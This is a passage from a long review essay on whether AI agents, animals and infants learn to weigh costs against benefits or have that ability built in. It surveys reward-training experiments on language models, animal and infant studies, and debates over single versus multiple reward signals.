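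Base models, which have learned only to predict text, provide some evidence for it. In *The Pain Axis*, the pain pattern was about as clear in the eleven base models as in the others. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. Most models with further training rated gains more strongly than equal losses when shown each amount separately. A base version of Llama 3.1 405B did the same, with average ratings of about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5 on a scale from −50 to +50.

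But ratings like these may have little bearing on what a model chooses. Marks and Vollberg also offered nine of the models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble. Five took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. These models handled simple trade-offs between stated gains and losses well, but their ratings of how the outcomes would feel did not reliably explain their choices better than the sums of money did.

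### The same model before and after training

The most direct test of emergence would be to run the points game on the same model before and after reward training, but no published study appears to have done this. Mikaelson and colleagues recommend repeating their tests on models that have not had safety training, but they had access only to finished commercial models.

The experiment is feasible. Base models often fail to follow instructions, which is partly why Tagliabue and colleagues left them out of the button task, but researchers could instead compare the probabilities a base model assigns to the digits 2 and 3. They could also control the training. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained 297 versions of one Llama model with different methods and data mixtures and tracked its preference between political parties. Researchers could run the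 points game on a similar set.

The closest existing comparison concerns good and bad internal states instead of described pain. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write about being in two zones with meaningless names. They then had each model reread the text while adding a positive or negative pattern to its activity during the passages about one zone only. They removed the pattern before asking which zone the model would continue in. Although the words were the same in every condition, five of the seven models were more likely to choose that zone when the pattern was more positive.

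Berg and Kaiser repeated the test on OLMo-2-32B at successive stages of its training. The effect was almost absent in the base model and still small after it had learned to imitate good answers. It appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. So training on preferences can strengthen the link between a positive or negative signal and a choice. But DPO does not involve trial and error, and the model gave up nothing by choosing the better zone, so the experiment does not show that the training taught it to weigh a cost against a benefit.

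Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, did follow a trade-off through reward training. They asked models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, where honesty conflicts with kindness. To the answers they fitted a formula that psychologists use for polite speech:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

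The three terms stand for being informative, making the listener feel good and appearing to have the right balance of the two. The weights $\omega$ represent how much each goal counts relative to the others. Murthy and colleagues estimated them repeatedly while training a Qwen and a Llama model with either DPO or PPO (the trial-and-error method used in the foraging and trading experiments). The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The final weights depended more on the starting model than on the training method or the data.

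Reward training evidently changed the relative weights of the three goals. It is less clear that this training created the weighing, because both models had already had instruction training when the study began. The formula also assumes that a speaker weighs the three goals, so fitting it produces weights even for a model that chooses its words in some other way.

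## How humans and animals come to weigh costs

Language models may have copied their trade-offs from people's writing. Animals and infants cannot have, so they must have inherited the ability to weigh costs, learned it from experience or done both. An animal could inherit the exchange rate between shocks and sugar, because its body makes shocks hurt and sugar taste good, and still have to learn to weigh one against the other.

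### Trade-offs in crabs and rats

Hermit crabs live in empty shells and prefer some kinds to others. In 2009, Elwood and Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs moved out, and fewer of them left if the shell was a preferred kind. In a separate experiment, the shocks gradually got stronger, and crabs in preferred shells left at a higher shock level. Like the break point in a progressive-ratio test, that level measures how much the crab values the shell.

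The crabs' behavior was more than a simple reflex, which would ignore the quality of the shell. But they need not have calculated anything. A crab might have one tendency to leave when shocked and another to stay in a good shell, and act on whichever is stronger. Natural selection could have set the strength of both tendencies, in which case the crabs would be sensitive to cost without having learned to be.

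In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, Magee and Elwood (2016) also exposed crabs to the smell of a predator. These crabs were less likely to abandon their shells when shocked than crabs that smelled nothing or a weak harmless odour. But a strong harmless odour also kept crabs in their shells, so the crabs may have been reacting partly to the strength of the smell rather than to danger.

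Crabs can also learn which places to avoid. Shore crabs hide in dark places, which protect them from predators. Smithsonian Magazine reports that after two rounds of shocks in one shelter, shore crabs learned to abandon that shelter. *Shock avoidance by discrimination learning* says that at least one other species has a natural preference for the dark. If the same is true of shore crabs, they were weighing a learned cost against an inherited preference.

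Rats weigh food against physical effort. In effort tests like the one with the barrier, healthy rats usually work for the large reward rather than take the small one. Damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, or to the brain's supply of dopamine (a chemical involved in reward), makes them settle for the small one more often, according to *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* (Silvetti, Vassena and colleagues, 2018). When experimenters make both options easy or both hard, rats with dopamine damage go back to choosing the large reward, so they still remember where it is and have the strength to get it. The damage therefore seems to change how much effort counts against food.

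Animals learn some of the quantities that go into such choices from experience. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, rats moved between food patches that ran down while they fed and refilled while they were away. The researchers used activity near the front of the brain to estimate how much the rats valued switching to another patch. Early in training, this value was only a little lower when a rat returned to a patch than when it had left. Late in training, it was much lower on return, even before the rat had received any food, so the rat apparently expected the patch to have refilled. The change appeared in three of the four rats. These rats had learned that patches refill, but they may not have had to learn how to use such facts when deciding whether to leave.

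Some inherited reactions interfere with learned trade-offs. Sidarus, Palminteri and Chambon (2019) explain in *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* that people tend to hold still when they expect a punishment, so they find it hard to learn tasks where they must act to avoid one. This makes sense if holding still is a built-in response that learning has to overcome.

### When the food loses its value

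The memorising robot in the warehouse kept making trips that were no longer worthwhile. Psychologists look for the same failure in animals with a procedure called outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, make the food less appealing, for example by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. They then test the rat at the lever without delivering food, so it cannot learn from pressing that the food has lost its appeal. After moderate training the rat presses much less, but after very long training it keeps pressing, which psychologists call a habit.

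Suppose the food is worth 1 to the rat and each press has a cost of 0.2. The rat could learn by trial and error to store a single value of 0.8 for pressing. If illness then makes the food worth −1, a rat that recalculates the value gets −1.2 and stops pressing. A rat that relies on the stored value keeps pressing, because its 0.8 already combines benefit and cost, like the estimates of the Atari agents that were penalized for each decision.

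A rat that stops pressing must be using the current worth of the food, but it may not be comparing that worth with the effort. It could just be following a rule of never working for food it doesn't want. A finer test would reduce the food's worth from 1 to only 0.5 and give the rat two levers, a light one that takes 0.2 worth of effort to press and a stiff one that takes 0.7. Both levers were worth pressing before the reduction. A rat that compares costs with benefits should now stop pressing the stiff lever but keep pressing the light one, although both give the same food.

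Theories differ on why practice makes a rat less flexible. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the brain has separate systems for planning and habit, and relies on whichever is less uncertain. Habits become more reliable with practice, so they gradually take over. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes an alternative in which planning takes up time that the animal could have used to earn rewards by habit. As its habits improve, the benefit of planning shrinks until it is no longer worth the delay. On this account, the well-trained rat ignores the value of its food because of an earlier trade-off between accuracy and time.

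Both theories equate habit with model-free learning, but Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call this match tenuous in key respects. A model-free learner may keep a record of how rewarding an action has been, whereas a habit could be a link between a situation and a movement, with no value attached.

### When people choose to plan

If planning has a cost, people should plan more when there is more to gain. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, tested this with a game in which players choose spaceships that fly to one of two planets, where the amount of treasure changes gradually. Each of two starting screens shows a different pair of ships, one that always flies to the red planet and one that always flies to the other planet. A player who finds a lot of treasure on the red planet can learn from reward alone to choose the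 same ship again. Only a player who uses a model of the game will also choose the red planet's ship on the other screen. The researchers used each player's choices to estimate a planning weight between 0 (pure habit) and 1 (pure planning).

Before each round, players learned from a cue whether the treasure was worth its normal number of points or five times as many. Among 98 players, the median planning weight was 0.65 at low stakes and 0.87 at high stakes. *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* reports the same effect in a sample of 205 people, who also performed better when the stakes were high.

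Players might have planned more only because large rewards make people try harder. To test this, the researchers gave another 100 people the same stakes in an older version of the game, where each ship reaches its usual planet only 70% of the time and planning earns no more than habit. The median planning weight was 0.17 at low stakes and 0.31 at high stakes, but the difference was not statistically reliable. These players had noticed the stakes, because they chose the option with the highest estimated value more consistently when more points were available.

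A comparison of costs and benefits would produce this pattern. Suppose that planning earns an extra 0.2 points per round and takes effort worth 0.5 points. Planning is not worthwhile at normal stakes, but multiplying the stakes by five raises the gain to 1 point, which is more than the effort. In the older game planning earns nothing extra, so raising the stakes does not make it worthwhile. Kool and colleagues point out that the theory based on uncertainty does not predict the effect, because larger rewards make neither system more accurate.

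The experiments varied the benefit of planning but not its cost. Evidence for the cost comes mainly from studies in which people choose between tasks and avoid the more demanding one unless the reward is large enough. In another experiment, players who had to remember two numbers during the spaceship game almost stopped planning, but they may have been unable to plan rather than unwilling to make the effort.

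Kool, Gershman and Cushman conclude that people perform an "on-line cost-benefit analysis". If so, the analysis must take little effort, because deciding how much to think is itself a form of thinking. They suggest that the brain avoids an endless regress of such decisions by keeping a running record of the reward each decision-making system has earned, minus the effort it required, and favouring the system with the better record. The brain would learn these records by trial and error, without planning.

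A single running record would not rise when a high-stakes cue appears, though. To respond to the cue, a player would need either a separate record for each level of stakes or a way of multiplying the expected gain by the stakes on the screen. Experimenters could tell these apart by suddenly offering twenty times the normal points, because only a player who multiplies would know immediately how much more valuable planning had become.

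### Putting a price on mental effort

Psychologists use the term cognitive control for the mental effort of overriding habits and distractions. In 2013, Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed that the brain estimates the expected value of control. For an amount of control $c$, this can be written as

$$\mathrm{EVC}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}\mid c] - \text{cost}(c)$$

The brain then exerts the amount with the highest value. In the invented example below, a moderate amount is best at first, but a large amount becomes best when every reward triples.

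| Amount of control | Expected reward | Cost | Net value | Net value if rewards triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Moderate | 8 | 1 | 7 | 23 |
| Large | 9 | 3 | 6 | 24 |

Resource-rational analysis applies similar reasoning to thought in general. Researchers specify a problem, the mental operations available and the cost of each, then work out the best strategy within those limits and compare it with what people do. This is the human counterpart of choosing computations by their value. *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences* (Ilut and Valchev, 2024) applies the idea to economic decisions. In its model, people learn how good an action is from its past results and from thinking about it. Thinking reduces their uncertainty, but the more uncertainty it removes, the more it costs. They therefore think harder in unfamiliar situations, where they are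 more uncertain, and otherwise rely on experience.

Ilut and Valchev built the cost of thinking into their model. Such an analysis can explain why a certain amount of thought is sensible, but not how people came to think that much, because evolution, learning and calculation on the spot could all lead to the same amount. Researchers who are free to choose the cost can also make many different behaviours look optimal, so the explanation is more convincing when they measure the cost separately.

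Sidarus and colleagues looked for signs of such a cost in a task with distractions. Participants chose between a left and a right button. One button gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and these odds sometimes swapped without warning. Arrows pointed left or right but had nothing to do with the reward. Participants learned to earn more rewards, but the arrows still biased their choices, especially when they were unsure which button was better. The researchers argue that ignoring the arrows takes effort, and that this effort is less worthwhile when the two buttons seem about equally good.

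The result has a simpler explanation. Suppose that the probability of pressing left is

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}}$$

where $d$ is how much better left seems and $b$ is a fixed push from the arrows. If the buttons seem equal, a push of 0.5 raises the probability from 50% to 62%. If $d$ is 2, the same push raises it only from 88% to 92%. The arrows would have more influence on uncertain people even if nobody ever considered the cost of ignoring them.

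Shenhav has since questioned what drives such choices. In a talk described in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (Hadi, 2026), he argued that people move towards situations they expect to feel better, and that goals emerge from this process instead of directing it. He also suggested that anxious people may avoid hard tasks because they vividly imagine failing, not because of the effort itself. If so, some of what experimenters measure as the cost of effort is the expected cost of failure, which people could learn from experience or reduce with practice.

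### Learning how much effort to make

The expected value of control says which amount of effort is best but not how a brain would discover it. The model that Silvetti and colleagues call the Reinforcement Meta-Learner discovers it through reward. It simulates the anterior cingulate cortex and two small regions in and near the brainstem that release dopamine and noradrenaline. One part of the model chooses actions. It learns the value $v$ of each action from reward and compares actions by

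$$v - \frac{C}{b}$$

where $C$ is the effort an action takes and $b$ is a "boost" that makes effort seem smaller. A second part chooses the boost, which is a whole number from 1 to 10. When the model receives a reward $R$, this second part learns from

$$R - 0.15\,b$$

Suppose a large reward is worth 4 and takes effort of 3, while a small one is worth 2 and takes none. With a boost of 1, the large reward scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the model takes the small one, and the second part receives 1.85. With a boost of 2, the large reward scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so the model takes it, and the second part receives 3.7. A boost of 3 would secure the same reward but leave only 3.55. The model therefore learns to choose 2. If the large reward took no effort, it would learn to choose 1. (The example leaves out the randomness in the model's choices and the effect of the boost on the values it learns.)

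In simulations, the model behaved much like the rats. It usually chose the large reward despite the effort, but chose the small one more often after Silvetti and colleagues weakened its dopamine signal. Its preference for the large reward returned when both options took equal effort, although it often took neither option when both were hard. The researchers had set the model's parameters by hand on simpler tasks and used the same values throughout, rather than fitting them to the rats' choices.

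The model's designers did, however, supply most of what it needed to weigh costs. They wrote in the effort cost $C$, a penalty of 0.15 per unit of boost, an option to stay put at no cost, and the subtraction of cost from value. The model's tendency to avoid effort comes entirely from that subtraction, because the signal that trains the boost contains only the reward and the penalty for boosting. The model learns how far to counter this tendency in each situation.

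Silvetti and colleagues also argue that motivation can emerge from this kind of learning. In one simulation, the model had to make three correct choices in a row to earn a reward. It learned to boost its dopamine signal during the early steps, before any reward was available, and got the first choice right 77% of the time and the last 98%. When a similar series of signals led to a reward whatever the model did, it learned not to boost, because boosting carried a penalty and didn't affect the outcome. The researchers call the boosting in the first case intrinsic motivation, although the model learned to boost only because doing so led to reward later.

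Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, say the same model adjusts effort to external reward. They associate intrinsic motivation with a newer version that also seeks information. With its parameters unchanged, the model could account for brain activity in three kinds of task that rival theories had each explained only in part. No study has yet directly tested the roles it gives to dopamine and noradrenaline. The researchers also built in a preference for staying with the current options in a foraging task, because people have this preference.

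Other researchers have proposed that motivation emerges from learning about rewards. Vassena and Gottlieb (2025), in *There's no such thing as a free lunch*, reply that such an account must also include costs, such as effort and uncertainty. Evolution could have supplied those costs to animals, much as Silvetti and colleagues supplied them to their model.

Some evidence suggests that people learn internal settings of this kind from reward. In *Reinforcement learning establishes a minimal metacognitive process*, the same punishments made people learn a movement faster or slower, depending on whether the task favoured fast or slow learning. A hardwired reaction to punishment would have changed everyone's learning speed in the same direction.

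### What infants expect of other people

Research on infants mostly concerns how they expect others to behave. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 ten-month-olds animated characters that had to make an effort to reach one another. In the first experiment, the main character jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach one target, and jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one to reach another.

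If the character acts to maximise reward minus cost, and the three barriers cost, say, 1, 2 and 3, these choices imply that it values the first target at between 1 and 2 and the second at between 2 and 3. It should therefore prefer the second. The infants then saw both targets with no barriers. They looked at the screen for about 28 seconds on average when the character chose the first target and 22 seconds when it chose the second. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect, so these infants seem to have expected the character to choose the target it had worked harder to reach.

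The infants might have been reacting to something simpler, such as the height or speed of the jumps, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different widths. The infants again looked longer when the character chose the target it had made less effort to reach. A rule that characters prefer whatever lies beyond the bigger obstacle could still explain these three results. The researchers argued against such rules partly by drawing on earlier experiments. Of the models they compared, only one that combined abstract costs and rewards could explain both sets of findings.

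These experiments do not show that infants weigh costs in their own choices, because someone can understand other people's trade-offs long before making similar trade-offs well. According to Kool and colleagues, children show almost no planning in the older spaceship game, and planning develops through adolescence. This late development does not prove that children learn to plan, since some changes, such as puberty, also come late without being learned.

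An ability that appears early is not necessarily innate. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* points out that a foal stands immediately after birth, so most of that ability must be genetic. A ten-month-old, however, has had thousands of waking hours in which to learn. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell from their experiments where the infants' expectations came from. Infants of that age cannot jump barriers, but they have watched other people act and have lifted their own arms against gravity. In Medical Xpress' *Ten-month-old infants determine the value of a goal* (2017), Ullman says that infants may start with a blank slate, with a rudimentary understanding that they build on, or with everything already in place.

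Studies of younger infants narrow the possible explanations somewhat. *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* (Liu, 2021) describes six-month-olds who watched a character jump over a barrier. The infants looked longer when the character jumped much higher than necessary, even if they had never seen it face an obstacle before. They showed no such preference when the barrier was out of the way, so they were not just more interested in high jumps.

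At three months, infants cannot yet reach for objects. Earlier researchers had found that a few minutes of picking up toys with Velcro-covered mittens helped infants of this age see that barriers make reaching harder. Liu tested whether they needed that practice. Infants who had not used the mittens watched a person reach over a barrier and touch an object, which lit up. When the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the person still reached in an arc than if the person reached straight for the object. The effect disappeared when the hand stopped short and the object lit up half a second later, so the infants seem to have needed to see the reach cause the light.

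Infants therefore don't need practice at reaching to have this expectation, which counts against the idea that they learn about effort only through their own actions. But even a three-month-old has spent hundreds of hours awake, often watching people reach for things by the shortest route. To rule out learning from such experience, researchers would have to test newborns or infants who had seen much less reaching.

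## Arguments over whether the capacity must be built in

Infants expect other people to weigh effort against reward long before they can jump a barrier themselves, and one explanation is that they are born with part of that understanding. Researchers disagree about whether an artificial agent needs something similar built in. Some expect a simple reward and a rich environment to produce the ability to weigh costs against benefits, while others think designers should keep the two separate or build in the calculation that compares them.

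### Pebbles and trade-offs

The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued for emergence in *Reward is enough* (2021). They hypothesised that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", as quoted in a reply by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). Their example is an agent that earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent may have to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches, learn how tides move pebbles and persuade people to help.

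Weighing costs against benefits is not on the paper's list of abilities, but the argument extends to it easily. An agent collects no pebbles while it walks to a distant beach, so it will collect more overall if it can judge whether the trip is worthwhile. The reward function doesn't need a separate penalty for walking, because the lost time already reduces the number of pebbles the agent can collect.

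Sutton makes a similar point in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). His example is someone who wants both a fancy car and a nice place to live but can't afford both. Sutton thinks the world forces this person to choose between two ways of getting one reward, though the choice looks like a conflict between two goals. He calls the idea that a single number is enough his "null hypothesis", and plans to keep it for as long as he can.

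The claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. When the interviewer asked why the paper doesn't explain how agents form models of the world, Sutton replied that reward is enough for the problem, but not for the solution. An agent needs a model to get reward, and the theory is that reward can drive it to build one. The trading agent that traded badly despite a correct reward is therefore not a counterexample, because a better learning method might have succeeded with the same reward.

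This also makes the hypothesis hard to test, since its defenders can blame any failure on the learning method or on an environment that was too simple. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complains that Silver and colleagues repeat the claim instead of offering specific evidence. Whether the capacity emerges depends heavily on how rich the environment is, since the warehouse robot has no reason to compare anything if its step cost never changes.

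### One number or several

Vamplew and colleagues agree that agents can learn by maximising reward, but they object to making the reward a single number. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the objection and replied that one number "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A simplified taxi, with invented figures, shows what a weighted combination can and can't do. It can drive in three styles, and its reward for a shift is

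$$R = \text{trips} - w\times\text{energy}$$

where $w$ is the price of a unit of energy.

| Driving style | Trips per shift | Energy per shift | Reward at $w=0.5$ | Reward at $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Medium | 6 | 7 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Fast | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The two reward functions have different optimal policies, although the taxi and the roads are the same. The taxi should drive fast at a price of 0.5 and slowly at a price of 1.

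Suppose the taxi learns at the lower price and the price then doubles. If it has stored only total rewards, it has a value of 5 for driving fast but no record of how much of that depends on energy. At the old price, the total would be 5 for ten trips using ten units of energy or for five trips using none. A taxi that had learned to predict trips and energy separately could apply the new price and switch to driving slowly at once.

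In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a list of rewards instead of a total. Vamplew and colleagues claim that the main practical advantage of this approach is that an agent following one set of priorities can also learn what it would need for others. The Atari agents that were penalized for each decision could not do this, because their estimates combined game points and penalties.

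Keeping rewards separate makes no difference if their weights never change. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that learning from several rewards with fixed weights is equivalent to ordinary learning from their weighted sum. Even when the rewards stay separate, the agent needs some rule for combining them before it can choose. According to *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main methods for handling several rewards still optimize the policy for a single measure calculated from those rewards.

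Defenders of a single reward could also include the price of energy in the taxi's input and vary it during training. The reward would still be one number, but a good learner would discover how the price affects it. The language-model agent that read data files had this opportunity and still ran a test before its first attempt at every price, so varying a visible price does not guarantee that an agent will use it. Separate signals make it much easier to re-weigh costs, but only those the designer thought to separate.

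Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as learning by imitation, and that an agent with a single reward might develop separate internal signals of its own. Evolution produced animals with hunger, thirst and pain by selecting for reproduction alone. But an artificial agent would have to change its own internal structure to develop such signals, so they think it more practical for engineers to supply them.

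Part of their case is about safety. The pebble collector reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. They also argue that people could more easily inspect and correct an agent that reports how it traded one goal against another. These would be reasons to design separate costs even if the ability to weigh them emerged on its own.

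### Goals that no price can express

No energy price makes the medium driving style the best in the taxi example, because it beats the slow style only when the price is below 0.4 and the fast style only when it is above about 1.33. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a weighted sum always misses such options, even when the designer wants them. For example, the medium style is the right choice if the taxi's owner forbids using more than 8 units of energy in any shift.

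The owner could still get that result from a single reward by adding a huge penalty for exceeding 8 units. The reward would then no longer be a simple weighted sum, and the taxi would have to track how much energy it had used.

Constrained reinforcement learning usually limits the average instead. The agent maximises the total of one quantity while keeping the expected total of another within bounds. If the taxi may use 8 units per shift on average, its best policy is to drive fast on three quarters of its shifts and slowly on the rest. It then averages 8.5 trips and exactly 8 units per shift.

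This mixture is never the single best option, whatever the penalty per unit of energy. At a penalty of 0.75, the fast and slow styles are equally good, and so is every mixture of them. At any other penalty, one style is better than all the mixtures. Many constrained methods therefore estimate the constrained quantity separately and adjust its penalty throughout training, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below it.

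Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and assume that the reward depends only on the latest step. They prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions, and the proof has a computer-checked version.

1. Any two options can be compared, even if the result is a tie.
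2. Preferences don't go round in a circle.
3. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.
4. If one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
5. Adding the same step to the start of two histories changes the strength of the preference between them only by that step's discount factor.

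A limit on average energy violates the third condition. The medium style meets the limit of 8 units and the fast style does not, so the medium style ranks higher under the goal. Now suppose the taxi drives slowly on half its shifts and uses either the medium or the fast style on the rest. Medium and slow shifts together average 5 trips for 4.5 units, while fast and slow shifts average 7 trips for 6 units. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with fast driving now ranks higher. With a single reward, the slow shifts would add the same amount to both averages, so the order could not change.

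In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon say they think animals have goals of this kind, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. They accept that a single reward can handle many drives, since hunger can be part of the situation and change how much food is worth. This weakens an argument by Vamplew and colleagues, who had treated changes in how much the brain values food relative to drink as evidence against a single reward.

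But an animal with a very large penalty for dying would also keep its risk low. An experimenter could tell the two apart by offering much more food for slightly more risk. An animal that trades risk for food at a fixed rate should accept once the offer is good enough, while one that has already reached a strict limit on risk should refuse any amount of food.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter standard, under which a single reward must rank all possible policies correctly, including the bad ones, because training often stops before it reaches the best. They prove that when a goal combines several rewards, only a weighted sum meets this standard. Apart from trivial cases, that excludes limits, strict priorities and maximizing the lowest of several scores. An agent trying to maximize its lowest score might have to choose between a point of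 one kind and a point of another. It should pick whichever kind it has less of, which requires remembering what it has already collected.

Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward, even when there are not several rewards to combine. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, including Singh and Precup, 2021) describes an agent that moves between two situations and must take a different action in each. Suppose the situations are rooms and the actions are switching on a red or a green lamp. The agent may use red in the first room and green in the second, or the reverse. A reward that makes both options optimal must make the two colours equally good in each room, so using red in both rooms is optimal too. The problem disappears if the agent also observes which colour it used last.

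*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can make any fixed rule of behaviour optimal with a single reward that gives the agent 1 when it follows the rule and −1 when it doesn't. But to write that reward, the designer has to know the right action in every situation. In the warehouse, the designer would have to work out before training which trips are worth making, so the designer, not the agent, would weigh the costs against the benefits.

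*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the modest conclusion from such results that designers should know what they give up by writing a reward. For example, a single reward can't treat two values, such as justice and mercy, as impossible to compare. Sutton answers that people compare such things all the time. Either way, the theorems are about which goals a designer can express as a reward. A fixed exchange rate between a cost and a benefit is a weighted sum, which a single reward can express, so the theorems give no reason to think that this kind of weighing has to be built in.

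### Merging scores in language-model training

Developers face the same choice when they train language models on several scores at once. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, a merged score varies less between answers than any of its parts. This may slow training, which depends on differences between good and bad attempts. For example, a merged score may rate an accurate but long answer the same as a short but inaccurate one.

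Strict priorities are an alternative, but they are easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to write research ideas and judges them on five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine. This formula was meant to put the primary criteria first, but an idea that meets every criterion scores 5, while one that fails two primary criteria and meets all the secondary ones scores 7.

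### Building in the calculation

Some cognitive scientists would build in more than separate signals. They argue that people start life with core knowledge, a small set of basic assumptions about objects and other people, and that machines need something equivalent. An observer who assumes that people act to gain rewards and avoid costs needs only a few examples to work out what a particular person likes and how much they mind effort. An observer without that assumption has to learn it from data, and may learn a shortcut instead.

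*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 8,400 short animations based on infant studies. Its cost-reward trials follow the experiment in which ten-month-olds watched a character make more effort for one object than for another. When both objects then appear together, a good model should give a higher surprise rating if the character goes to the object it made less effort for.

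The researchers compared two models. BIPaCK has a physics simulator and a planner built in. It assumes that the character chooses a path that maximises

$$r_g - \sum_t C(s_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $r_g$ is the reward for reaching object $g$ and $C$ is the cost of moving from one position to the next. From the earlier videos, it estimates how much the character likes each object and how costly movement is, and then predicts what the character will do. ToMnet-G is a neural network that learns to predict paths from examples and has no built-in idea of cost or reward.

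The scores below show how often each model rated the surprising video higher than the expected one in the cost-reward trials, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the model had trained on | BIPaCK | ToMnet-G |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of trial | 95% | 89% |
| Cost-reward trials of one type, tested on the other type | 94% | 48% |
| The three other scenarios, with no cost-reward trials | 92% | 75% |

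Individual people scored 87% on average. The network did as well as people on familiar kinds of trial but no better than chance on a new type, while the built-in model performed almost the same on both.

Even the network's 75% is weak evidence that it weighs costs against rewards, because a model can get half of the cost-reward trials right by expecting the character to take the easy route. In those trials, the object that the character likes less is behind a harder obstacle, and the network scored 95%. In the other half, the two objects are equally easy to reach, so only the character's preference matters, and the network scored 55%. Shu and colleagues found that it used a similar shortcut in another part of the benchmark.

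The comparison favours built-in knowledge for trials like these, but it doesn't show that the knowledge has to be built in. The network did worst after training on a single type of cost-reward trial, and better after training on three other scenarios, which provided more variety. BIPaCK also needs an accurate three-dimensional description of each scene and a ready-made model of physics. Shu and colleagues conclude that a model must either acquire the right representations or have them built in, and they suggest additional training data as one way to acquire them.

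In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) ran related tests with simple shapes moving around a grid. A model has to recognise, for example, that a character fetches a key only because a barrier blocks the way to its goal. Unlike AGENT, which trains and tests models on many different splits of the data, BIB has one fixed split that requires a model to combine what it learned in several training scenarios. The deep-learning models of the time failed to reason as infants do. But BIB doesn't test trade-offs between costs and rewards, and results from 2021 are a poor guide to what networks can learn now.

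Both benchmarks also provide only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because the models evaluate other agents' choices without making any trade-offs themselves. ToMnet-G learned by reducing its prediction error and received no reward for good decisions. An agent whose own mistakes reduce its reward might learn about costs differently.

### Letting a search choose the reward

A middle position is that what looks built in may itself be the product of a search. Singh, who later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, had worked on this idea a decade earlier. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an agent's reward from its fitness, which stands for reproductive success. Evolution selects for fitness, but an animal learns from rewards such as the taste of food. The best reward function is then the one that leads a learning agent to the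 highest fitness on average:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the agent's whole life when it learns from reward $r$, and $F(h)$ is its fitness. The inner search is the agent learning how to earn its reward within each life. The outer search compares whole lives and keeps the reward function that produced the fittest agents. The researchers tried out many reward functions rather than simulating evolution.

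In the first experiment, an agent lived in a small grid with two boxes that contained food when closed. An opened box took 10 steps on average to close again. Walking to the other box took fewer steps, so going back and forth was usually better than waiting.

Fitness was the amount of food eaten. When the reward depended only on eating, even the best reward function produced agents that mostly stood near one box and waited. The best of the 54,000 reward functions tested also made opening a box more rewarding than merely being hungry. With it, the agent learned to run between the boxes and ate more. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat, so the search had found a reward function that balanced the two activities.

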